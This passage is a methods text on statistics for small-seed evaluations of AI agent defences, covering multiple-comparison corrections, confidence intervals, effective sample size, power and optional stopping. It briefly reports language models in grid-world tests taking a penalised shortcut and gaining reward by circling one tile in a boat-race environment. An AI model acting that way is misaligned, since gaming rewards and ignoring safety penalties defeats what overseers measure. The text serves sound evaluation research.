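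Differences in damage are likely to be asymmetric, because many defences add a little damage in most episodes and prevent a lot in a few. Suppose a defence adds one point of damage on 90% of seeds and prevents nine points on the other 10%, so that its average effect is zero. In 35% of ten-seed experiments, none of the rare seeds appears and all ten differences are −1. An exact sign-flip or signed-rank test then gives p = 0.002. The t-test is no better, because its standard error is zero. These results correctly show that the defence usually does slight harm, but they aren't reliable evidence about average damage. The only remedies are to run more seeds or to deliberately include severe cases.

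*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares tests for unpaired training runs and advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per algorithm, because these tests gave too many false positives in very small samples. The permutation test in the paper used random shuffles. If a test instead lists every arrangement and counts ties as equally extreme, its false positive rate can't exceed the significance level when the labels are interchangeable, so the problem probably lies in the implementation. Experimenters still have to justify the assumption that the labels are interchangeable.

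### Twelve comparisons, and which one counts

Testing four defences against three attacks gives twelve comparisons with the undefended agent. If none of the defences works and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. Each of the twelve comparisons then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The smallest p-value eight pairs can give is 0.0078, so at least nine pairs are needed. With nine pairs, a result passes only if all nine are discordant in the same direction. With ten pairs, a split of nine to none or ten to none among the discordant pairs would pass, but nine to one would not.

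Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Here are three invented defences, each compared with no defence on ten seeds:

| Defence | Discordant seeds | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
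|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| B | 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| C | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Only A passes under Bonferroni, while all three pass under Holm. Holm's method still keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose k of the comparisons involve no real effect. When Holm's method reaches the first of these, at least k comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of the k p-values falls that low is at most 5%. Neither method requires independent tests, so both remain valid when all the comparisons share their seeds.

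Holm's first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, so twelve comparisons still need at least nine pairs. *GraphNetz* gives about 0.375 as the smallest adjusted signed-rank p-value for five seeds, six times the unadjusted minimum of 0.0625.

Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, reanalysed a comparison between two reward functions for an agent that assigns electric cars to charging stations. They compared four outcomes in each of six traffic scenarios, which made 24 tests, each on seven shared seeds. In one scenario, the newer reward function appeared to reduce the energy delivered (p = 0.031), the number of vehicles served (p = 0.031) and the completion rate (p = 0.047). None of these differences was significant after Holm's correction, which required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002.

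With seven pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, which can pass a correction for at most three comparisons. No result could therefore have stayed significant after correction for 24 comparisons, which requires at least ten seeds. Moumni and colleagues point out that correcting for 36 tests would not have changed the conclusion. Restricting the analysis to the four outcomes in one scenario would not have changed it either, because the threshold would have been 0.0125, still below 0.016.

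The pairing was also weaker than it looked, because the simulator and the agents drew from a single random number generator, the same fault described earlier for the spot-checking defence. Traffic demand had its own seed and matched in all 42 pairs of runs, but the record of charging-station failures differed in every pair.

The easiest way to avoid a harsh correction is to choose one primary comparison before the first run, such as attack success with the defence off and on under the strongest attack. That comparison can be tested at the full 0.05 threshold, where six discordant seeds, all in the same direction, would be significant. The paper can still report the other comparisons with unadjusted p-values if it calls them exploratory. Choosing the primary comparison after looking at all twelve is equivalent to testing all twelve without a correction. A dated plan, published or at least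 stored with the seeds, lets readers check whether the choice came before the runs.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value above 0.05 means that chance could plausibly explain the data, not that chance is the best explanation. The signpost result isn't significant by the exact test, but the best estimate of the effect is a 50-point reduction in attack success. If a defence stopped the attack on half of all seeds and never helped the attack, only 38% of ten-seed experiments would produce the at least six discordant pairs that the exact test requires.

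Moumni and colleagues interpret their own results as insufficient evidence at seven seeds. In another comparison, they tested whether agents performed differently when given four extra inputs about the charging stations. For one type of agent, the average differences in completion rate and delivered energy were about as large as their standard deviations across seeds, with unadjusted p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. After correction for eight tests, no p-value was below 0.5. This does not prove that the inputs are irrelevant, because the corrected test could not have reached significance with only seven seeds.

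They also tested whether fixing the shared generator changed the effect of the reward function. The smallest of the eight p-values was 0.22, but the first Holm threshold was 0.006, again below 0.016, the lowest p-value the test could produce. The fix may have changed that effect a lot or not at all, since this test could not have confirmed even a large change.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a defence is harmless, either. If a paper reports "no significant increase in false alarms" on ten shared seeds, the defence may have added none, or it may have raised more than its rival on five seeds and fewer on none, which gives a p-value of 0.0625. To claim that two defences are equally good, an experimenter needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter in use.

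One defence is not shown to be better than another just because only one of them has a significant result. Defence C in the table above stopped the attack on six seeds and helped it on none (p = 0.031), while the signpost defence stopped it on five and helped it on none (p = 0.0625). Their results differ by only one seed. To compare them, the experimenter needs a paired test of one against the other.

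## Confidence intervals when episodes are few

A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the effect in the signpost experiment, which the p-value of 0.0625 doesn't. With only ten seeds, though, the usual formula gives a poor interval.

### The textbook interval

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For a success rate r measured on n seeds, this leads to the interval found in most textbooks:

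```
r ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r) / n )

8 of 10:   0.8 ± 0.248   =   55% to 105%
3 of 10:   0.3 ± 0.284   =    2% to 58%
0 of 10:   0   ± 0       =    0% to 0%
```

The first interval includes impossible rates. The last has zero width, as if ten failed attacks proved that an attack can never succeed.

The formula fails because it computes the standard error from the measured rate instead of the true one. When the measured rate happens to be close to 0% or 100%, the standard error shrinks and the interval becomes too narrow. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 90%. In 35% of ten-seed experiments, it will succeed on all ten seeds, and the interval will run from 100% to 100%. Across all possible outcomes, the "95%" interval contains the true rate in only 65% of experiments.

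### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson

The Wilson interval repairs this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate. A rate p belongs to the interval if the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving the resulting quadratic equation for p gives:

```
z = 1.96

centre      =  (r + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width  =  z / (1 + z²/n) × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² )

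8 of 10:   0.717 ± 0.227   =   49% to 94%
3 of 10:   0.356 ± 0.248   =   11% to 60%
```

The interval is centred on the rate after adding about 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the data, which pulls the centre from the measured rate towards 50%. The interval therefore still has some width at 0 successes in 10 episodes, and it never extends beyond 0% or 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. With k successes on n seeds, its limits are:

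```
lower limit:   the p at which  P(k or more successes)   =  0.025
upper limit:   the p at which  P(k or fewer successes)  =  0.025
```

If the true success rate were 44.4%, there would be a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes in ten attacks, so 44.4% is the lower confidence limit for 8 of 10. The earlier bound for alarm-free tests comes from the one-sided version of this calculation.

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
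|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 attacks succeed | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 3 of 10 attacks succeed | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 20 clean episodes have an alarm | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% |

For the attack that succeeds on 90% of seeds, the Wilson interval contains the true rate in 93% of ten-seed experiments and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 98.7%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it. Wilson is the better default for describing an attack success rate, while Clopper–Pearson suits a claim that must not be too optimistic, such as an upper limit on a defence's false-positive rate.

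### Simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators of language models should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem for small benchmarks. They tested the alternatives on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 evaluations at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate (its coverage).

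In small samples, the textbook interval contained the true rate much less often than its stated level. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did well.

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After k successes and n − k failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 8 successes in 10 episodes, it runs from 48% to 94%, almost the same as Wilson's interval. Unlike Wilson's interval, it contains the true rate with 95% probability if the starting assumption is right.

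The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated rates came from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew rates from other distributions, some Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of the textbook intervals.

In a published evaluation on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some models' textbook confidence intervals extended beyond 100% and others shrank to a single point.

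### Intervals for a paired difference

The intervals for 8 of 10 and 3 of 10 each describe one configuration. An interval for the defence's effect has to use the seed-by-seed differences, and there are several ways to construct one.

The **t-interval** is the average difference plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. In the signpost experiment, the average is 50 points, the standard error is 16.7 and the multiple for ten seeds is 2.26, so the interval runs from 12 to 88 points.

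The **bootstrap** draws ten seeds at random from the ten available, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

**Newcombe's interval**, named after the statistician Robert Newcombe, combines the Wilson limits of the two configurations. Let r₁ and r₂ be the success rates with the defence off and on, l and u their lower and upper Wilson limits, and φ the correlation across seeds, which is 0.33 here:

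```
lower  =  (r₁ − r₂) − √( x² − 2φxy + y² )     x = r₁ − l₁,   y = u₂ − r₂
upper  =  (r₁ − r₂) + √( v² − 2φvw + w² )     v = u₁ − r₁,   w = r₂ − l₂
```

The expression under each root has the same form as the variance of a paired difference, so a positive correlation narrows the interval. One version shrinks positive correlations towards zero in small samples, which here widens the interval from 14–70 points to 8–73.

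**Toshiro Tango's interval** extends Wilson's idea to pairs. For each candidate difference, it estimates the probabilities of the two kinds of discordant seed by maximum likelihood, requiring them to produce that difference. It includes the candidate if the measured difference is within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from those probabilities. At a candidate difference of zero, this check is the large-sample McNemar test.

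| Method | Original outcomes (5 to 0) | One success moved (6 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 12 to 88 points | −1 to 101 points |
| Bootstrap | 20 to 80 points | 10 to 90 points |
| Newcombe | 14 to 70 points | 2 to 76 points |
| Tango | 8 to 76 points | −2 to 79 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

For the original outcomes, every interval excludes zero while the exact test is not significant. The experimenter therefore has to decide which to trust.

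The exact test is more reliable than the t-interval for judging whether chance could explain the result. It assumes only that each discordant seed is equally likely to go either way if the defence does nothing. The t-interval assumes that the average difference roughly follows a bell curve and is independent of its estimated variance. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, yes-or-no outcomes break the second assumption. Suppose the defence had stopped the attack on four seeds and helped it on none. The t-interval would run from 3 to 77 percentage points and exclude zero, but even if the defence did nothing, four discordant seeds would all go the same way one time in eight.

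The t-interval is more reliable across all possible experiments than this case suggests. With ten pairs and a defence that makes no difference, it wrongly excludes zero in at most about 5.3% of experiments. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test is stricter than it needs to be, which partly explains the gap between 0.0625 and 0.05. But an experimenter who named the exact test in advance can't then use a t-interval that excludes zero to claim significance.

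Tango's interval is a better choice for the size of the effect than the t-interval, which has the same weakness as the textbook interval. If a defence stopped the attack on 90% of all seeds and never helped it, all ten differences would be equal in 35% of ten-seed experiments. The t-interval would then have zero width, and overall it would contain the true effect only 65% of the time. In simulations of paired evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues also found poor coverage in small samples for both the central-limit interval and the bootstrap.

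The signpost defence is simpler to analyse because, with aligned streams and exact replay, it can never help the attack. Its effect is therefore the share of seeds on which it stops an attack. It stopped the attack on 5 of 10 seeds, which gives a Wilson interval of 24% to 76% and a Clopper–Pearson interval of 19% to 81%.

### Resampling five seeds

The bootstrap is popular because it needs no formula, but with five seeds its intervals are much too narrow. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is about 11% too small, because they vary around the average of the five seeds instead of the true average. The interval also extends roughly 1.96 of these standard deviations to each side, whereas a t-interval for five seeds extends 2.78 standard errors.

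With five seeds, the bootstrap interval is a little over 60% as wide as the t-interval. If the seeds' results follow a bell curve, a "95%" bootstrap interval contains the true average only about 85% of the time. Increasing the number of resamples from 10,000 to a million doesn't correct this, because it reduces only the noise from resampling.

The problem is worse for yes-or-no outcomes. If an attack succeeds on 80% of seeds, it will succeed on every seed in about a third of five-seed experiments. Every bootstrap resample then consists of five successes, so the interval has zero width.

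### A hundred episodes on five seeds

So far, each seed has produced one episode. Many experiments run several episodes per seed, for instance when the seed fixes the layout or the agent's training. Running 20 episodes on each of five seeds gives 100 outcomes, but they are not all independent.

The unit of replication is whatever the experimenter independently repeats, and the right unit depends on the claim. It is the episode for a claim about one particular layout, the layout for a claim about layouts in general, and the trained agent for a claim about a training method. Osei's cleaning world has only one layout, so running more episodes in it cannot show how much the result would vary on other layouts.

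How much the extra episodes are worth depends on how similar the episodes of one seed are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two episodes that share a seed. It equals the share of the outcomes' total variance that lies between seeds. If a single outcome has variance σ², the sum of m episodes from one seed has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². For independent episodes it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

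```
design effect       =  1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective episodes  =  total episodes / design effect

5 seeds, 20 episodes each, ρ = 0.5:

design effect       =  1 + 19 × 0.5  =  10.5
effective episodes  =  100 / 10.5    =  9.5
```

The 100 episodes give about as much information as 9.5 independent ones. Running more episodes on the same five seeds would hardly help, because the effective number of episodes can't exceed 10, the number of seeds divided by ρ. Spreading the same 100 episodes over more seeds would help a lot.

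| 100 episodes, arranged as | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds × 20 episodes | 34 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 20 seeds × 5 episodes | 71 | 33 | 20 |
| 50 seeds × 2 episodes | 91 | 67 | 50 |
| 100 seeds × 1 episode | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real evaluations. One used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template. A small language model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that treated the 100 problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

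Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage to 85%. This remedy also fails when there are very few groups. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, 95% intervals from resampling whole code repositories contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories. When all 40 came from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because every resample was that same repository.

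Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, problems from 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten variants per template, the interval has to be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times as wide. These wider intervals contained the true score 93% of the time. An experimenter could do the same in a grid world by estimating ρ on an earlier set of layouts. But ρ depends on the agent as well as the task, so a value measured on one agent may not suit another.

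### Repeating an episode that cannot change

When a fully seeded episode replays exactly, ρ is 1 and repeating it adds no information. Suppose the experimenter runs each of seeds 1000 to 1009 ten times in both configurations. The attack now succeeds in 80 of 100 undefended episodes, and the Wilson interval narrows from 49–94% to 71–87%. The exact p-value for the defence falls from 0.0625 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, even though the data still cover only ten distinct seeds.

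Experiments on language models come close to this when the model always chooses its most likely output. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, concedes that the 40 trials in one test came from only 18 distinct scenarios, so the Wilson intervals wrongly assume independence and the effective sample size is closer to 18. In another test, none of 141 successful attacks left the trace that a detector looks for. The upper limit for the true rate of such traces is 2.7% if every trial is counted separately, but 29.9% if only the nine distinct groups of trials are counted.

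*Membrane* (2026) tested its guard for language-model agents on 320 harmful prompts with three seeds. It calculated Wilson intervals from a single pass, because all three seeds use the same prompts. For a guard that lets none of the 320 through, the interval's upper limit on the miss rate is 1.2%. Pooling the three seeds would wrongly lower that limit to 0.4%, even though no new prompts were tested.

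When reruns of the same seed can differ, averaging them reduces the noise in that seed's result but doesn't increase the number of seeds. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory-poisoning defences in ordinary use, accuracy on the main questions differed by up to 3 points between reruns of the same conversation. The study therefore combines three runs into one answer per question by majority vote. This avoids counting reruns as extra samples, but it changes what the score measures, since a question that the agent gets right two times in three counts as fully correct. Averaging the three runs would avoid this.

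### Language models in the 2017 grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B) in all nine of the 2017 grid-world environments. Each model played 100 episodes per environment, 20 on each of five seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The prompt included the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but not an explanation of the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe.

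In the Absent Supervisor environment, a short path to the goal crosses a penalised tile. The penalty lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden safety score. All four models tended to take the short path whether or not a supervisor was present, and all had a lower hidden score than observed reward.

For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the printed hidden score is 12.30 ± 3.48. The averages for the five seeds were 11.55, 16.35, 13.80, 6.05 and 13.75. The figure of 3.48 is their population standard deviation, which divides the squared distances from the mean by five. It describes how much these five seeds differ from one another, and a reader who takes it as a 95% interval will be overconfident. A t-interval for the average needs the sample standard deviation, which divides by four:

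```
sample standard deviation  =  3.89
standard error             =  3.89 / √5  =  1.74
95% interval               =  12.30 ± 2.78 × 1.74  =  7.5 to 17.1
```

With five seeds, multiplying the printed figure by 1.39 gives the same half-width. Resampling the five averages gives a bootstrap interval from 9.1 to 14.9, which is only 60% as wide.

The wider interval is safer to report than the 9.4 to 15.2 we would get by treating all 100 episodes as independent, because five seeds can't show that the seed hardly matters. The narrower interval may still be reasonable, since variation within each seed would by itself produce most of the spread between seeds. The estimated intraclass correlation is only about 0.02, which makes the 100 episodes as informative as about 73 independent ones. But an estimate from five seeds is very uncertain, and the usual method gives a range from zero to about 0.35.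 At 0.35, the 100 episodes would be only as informative as 13 independent ones.

Some differences between models are large enough to detect with five seeds. In Boat Race, an agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile instead of completing laps. GPT-5-mini did this and had a hidden score of 12.7, with a t-interval from 10.6 to 14.8. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4, with an interval from 47.7 to 49.2.

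The result in Distributional Shift, where the obstacles move after training, is less clear. Çağatan and Zhao write that Qwen3-235B-Thinking improves on the other models there, and it scored 27.6 points more than GPT-5-mini. If the two models' seeds were unrelated, the 95% interval for this difference is 8 to 47 points. If each seed set up the same worlds for both models, the analysis should be paired, and the interval is −2 to 57. The paired interval is wider because the two models' scores have a correlation of −0.78 across seeds. In Absent Supervisor, the correlation is +0.85, but it falls to −0.56 without seed 4. Five seeds are too few to tell whether the pairing helped.

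## How many seeds an experiment needs

A power calculation requires choosing a statistical test and guessing the effect size. Doing one before the first run would often have shown that five seeds were too few.

### Power, step by step

Take a defence that stops the attack on a fixed share s of all seeds and never causes a new success. Every discordant seed then favours the defence, and McNemar's exact test is significant at the 5% level once there are six of them. The power is therefore the probability that at least six of the n seeds are discordant:

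```
P(k)   =  C(n,k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(n−k)       exactly k discordant seeds

power  =  P(6) + P(7) + ... + P(n)

n = 10, s = 1/2:   (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024  =  0.38
```

| Share of seeds on which the defence stops the attack | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 20 seeds | 50 seeds | Seeds for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 78 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 39 |
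| 30% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | 15 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.97 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 9 |

The last column gives the smallest n at which the power reaches 0.8. With a share of one half, 14 seeds give a power of 0.79 and 15 give 0.85. With a share of one fifth, 38 seeds give 0.7996, just short of the target. Dividing eight by the share gives a quick estimate that is slightly higher than the number of seeds needed.

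The share is measured over all seeds, not just those where the attack succeeds, so testing a defence against a weaker attack takes more seeds. If an attack works on only 40% of seeds without the defence, a defence that stops half of the successful attacks has a share of 20%, and testing it takes 39 seeds. Against an attack that always works, the same defence would have a share of 50%, and testing it would take 15.

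The number of seeds needed also depends on the test and the number of comparisons. If the experimenter names the mid-p version in advance, five discordant seeds are enough, and power at ten seeds with a share of one half rises from 0.38 to 0.62. If the experimenter makes twelve comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, each comparison needs nine discordant seeds. Reaching 80% power then takes 21 seeds with a share of one half and 56 with a share of one fifth.

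A defence that sometimes helps the attack needs more seeds for the same net effect. Let b be the share of seeds on which it stops the attack and c the share on which it causes a new success. The usual large-sample formula for 80% power is:

```
n  ≈  [ 1.96 × √(b + c)  +  0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²) ]²  /  (b − c)²

b = 0.2, c = 0:     n ≈ 37
b = 0.3, c = 0.1:   n ≈ 76
```

Both defences lower attack success by 20 points, but testing the second takes about twice as many seeds. The formula gives slightly too few seeds; the exact number for the first defence is 39.

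The halting defence in the signpost experiment doesn't need the exact test if every run replays exactly, because one discordant seed then proves that the defence stops some attacks. If one fifth of seeds are discordant, the chance of finding at least one in ten is 89%, while the exact test has a power of 0.6%. The number of seeds should then depend on how precisely the experimenter wants to estimate the discordant share. When that share is near one half, a Wilson interval extends 20 percentage points to each side with 21 seeds and 10 points with 93.

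### Why small significant studies report large effects

If six of ten seeds are discordant, all in the same direction, the difference is 60 percentage points. No smaller observed difference can be significant with ten seeds under the exact test, whatever the true effect. The minimum is 30 points with 20 seeds and 12 points with 50. An experiment with few seeds can therefore reach significance only if the observed effect is large.

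Suppose a defence truly stops the attack on 20% of seeds, many teams test it, and only the significant results appear in print.

| Seeds per team | Share of teams with a significant result | Average effect those teams report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 61 points |
| 20 | 20% | 33 points |
| 50 | 95% | 21 points |

The ten-seed papers would overstate the effect threefold even if no team made a mistake. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error.

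A sign error can occur only if the defence stops the attack on some seeds and makes it succeed on others. Suppose a defence stops the attack on 30% of seeds and makes it succeed on another 20%, for a true benefit of 10 percentage points. With ten seeds, only 1.5% of experiments would be significant, and about 7% of those would show the defence helping the attack. Every significant experiment would report an effect of at least 60 points in one direction or the other, at least six times the true size.

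An effect can look large when none exists. Colas and colleagues compared a learning algorithm with itself on a simulated running robot, using five seeds for each side. The difference was significant (p = 0.031), with a bootstrap interval of 259 to 1,564 points of reward. Any 5% test sometimes produces such false findings, but with only five noisy runs on each side, the estimated difference in a false finding is also large.

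### Which effect to plan for

A power calculation is accurate only if the effect it assumes is accurate. Many experimenters estimate that effect from a pilot, a small trial run before the real experiment. In a second comparison, Colas and colleagues ran two different algorithms with five seeds each and found a difference of 1,382 points of reward, with p = 0.1. If the true difference was that large, an experiment with five seeds per algorithm had a 51% chance of missing it, and one with ten had a 19% chance. They then ran ten seeds of each and got p = 0.0037.

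The method worked there, but a five-seed pilot gives an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues show that the estimate is 6% too low on average. When results follow a bell curve, it is at least 40% too low in about one pilot in six. For an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, an experimenter with an accurate estimate would run 17 seeds per algorithm, while one whose estimate was 40% too low would run 7. By the same one-sided formula, those 7 seeds have a power of only about 46%. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 seeds in the pilot and more seeds in the experiment than the calculation gives.

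A pilot's estimate of the effect is at least as uncertain as its estimate of the standard deviation. If the ten signpost seeds were a pilot, the best estimate of the share would be 50%, which would require 15 seeds. But the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 19%, which would require roughly 40 seeds, to 81%, which would require 9. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision. If an operator would deploy the defence only if it stopped the attack on at least 20% of seeds, the experiment needs 39 seeds, whatever the pilot's result.

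*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a planned sample. The researchers tested language-model agents on long computer-security tasks, including one where the agent has to find a value early on and use it many steps later. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed this task. From the logs, it appeared never to find the value because it kept trying to log in to one service instead of browsing the others. The researchers wrote a message that identified each service for the agent, and a placebo message of the same length with no useful information.

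Shao and colleagues used a five-seed pilot to settle the design. The agent found the value in 5 of 5 runs with the guidance, 4 of 5 with the placebo and 2 of 5 with no message. They calculated the power of McNemar's test from the expected number and direction of discordant pairs, both by approximation and by exact enumeration, and arrived at 92 new seeds. They fixed the seeds, messages, run order and analysis in advance and excluded the pilot from the final result.

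Software faults cut short five of the placebo runs, which left 87 pairs. The agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with guidance and 65.5% with the placebo. Of the 32 discordant pairs, 29 favoured the guidance and 3 the placebo (p = 0.000003). The missing runs can't have created this result, because the published counts imply that the guided agent found the value on all five of those seeds. Completing the placebo runs could only have added concordant pairs or more pairs favouring the guidance. With as many discordant pairs as occurred, 92 seeds had 80% power to detect a difference of about 18 points by the formula above, so the sample was more than large enough to detect the 30 points observed.

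The larger sample also reversed the pilot's result. On five seeds, the agent succeeded 4 times with the placebo and 2 times with no message. On 85 seeds, it succeeded 64.7% of the time with the placebo and 72.9% with no message. The pilot probably had the direction wrong, although the difference on 85 seeds may also be due to chance.

### Choosing seeds after seeing the results

A result from a fixed seed is repeatable even if the experimenter chose the seed because of its result. Suppose a defence does nothing useful but changes the agent's behaviour enough that, on each seed, the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding with the defence off and an independent 50% chance with it on. On average, the attack will succeed only with the defence off on a quarter of seeds. An experimenter who runs 50 seeds has an 84% chance of finding at least ten like this. If the experimenter publishes only those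 ten, they will show attack success falling from 100% to 0% with p = 0.002, and every reader who reruns them will get the same table.

An experimenter can gradually bias the choice of seeds without intending to, by replacing a seed that crashed, dropping a layout that seemed odd, or keeping the demonstration seeds on which the defence first looked good. Patterson and colleagues warn against tuning the seed. They also advise against removing a run in which the agent's learning broke down, or repeating it with a different seed, because the breakdown may be the algorithm's real behaviour. Some agents in their tests learned to jump straight off a cliff, and such runs may be the most important ones in a safety experiment.

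Patterson and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, with 30 runs instead of the original paper's five. At first their average was lower than the published one. It matched closely once they added a phase of 10,000 random steps that was in the code but not in the paper. Their runs still varied more than the published ones, and the closest match came when they kept only the best five of 30 seeds for each algorithm.

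The published curves mark the range from the worst run to the best, and five ordinary runs will usually span a narrower range than thirty, so this doesn't show that the original team selected its seeds. But a reader can't tell from the curves whether it did. An experimenter can prevent this doubt by fixing the list of seeds before the runs, for example as consecutive numbers from a seed base, and reporting the results for all of them.

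### Adding seeds until the result is significant

In the signpost experiment, all five discordant seeds favoured the defence, which gives p = 0.0625. An experimenter might be tempted to run a few more. One more discordant seed in the defence's favour would lower the p-value to 0.031. If the next one goes against the defence, the experimenter can still run more seeds.

Running the exact test after every discordant seed and stopping at the first significant result is called optional stopping, and it means the significance level no longer limits the chance of a false finding. If the defence makes no difference, that chance is 10.7% by the twentieth discordant seed, compared with 4.1% for a single test at that point. With no limit on the number of seeds, a significant result is certain eventually.

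Stopping early because the results look hopeless is less harmful. It reduces statistical power but can't create false findings, as long as the experimenter reports having found nothing.

The simplest valid way to add seeds is to treat the first batch as a pilot and start again on new seeds, as Shao and colleagues did. However, this wastes the pilot's data.

**Group-sequential tests** keep all the data. The experimenter decides in advance when to look at the results and divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among those looks. With looks at 10 and 20 seeds and 2.5% for each, significance requires at least seven discordant seeds in the same direction at either look. If the defence stops the attack on half of all seeds, the test has 94% power, compared with 98% for a single test at 20 seeds, and a 17% chance of finishing after ten seeds. If the defence stops the attack on 80% of seeds,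 that chance rises to 88%. More refined versions account for the overlap between looks and lose less power.

*AdaStop* (2023) applies group-sequential tests to comparisons of several learning agents at once. It adapts the number of training runs to the results, stopping as early as it can, and provably keeps the chance of any false finding across all the comparisons low. This suits learning agents because each run takes a lot of compute and the experimenter seldom knows in advance how much the agents will differ. *AdaStop* also argues that fewer than five runs per algorithm are generally not enough.

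**Anytime-valid tests** let the experimenter look after every seed and stop whenever they like. A simple one for paired seeds asks how much better a biased coin explains the discordant seeds than a fair coin does, averaged over every possible bias:

```
evidence  =  2^m / [ (m + 1) × C(m,k) ]       m discordant seeds, k in the rarer direction

5 to 0:   32 / 6    =   5.3
7 to 0:   128 / 8   =  16
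8 to 0:   256 / 9   =  28.4
```

If the defence makes no difference, the probability that this number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter checks. Significance therefore takes eight discordant seeds in a row instead of six. With a share of one half, reaching 80% power takes up to 19 seeds, compared with 15 for a single planned test. The extra seeds seem worthwhile, because they let the experimenter continue after a result like five to none. The experimenter has to plan on this test from the start, though, because switching to it after the ordinary test has failed gives a second chance at a false positive.

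### Advice and practice

Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims about a learning algorithm. Even 30 can be too few when the results are very skewed. They allow three runs in some cases, such as when both the agent and the environment are deterministic.

Their example of skew is DQN, a standard algorithm, in a small navigation task where about 5% of training runs end very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the bad ones, in which case the experimenter would report an average that is too high and a spread that is too small. In this task, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave an accurate average. A 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run requires 59 runs, the same number needed, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 5%.

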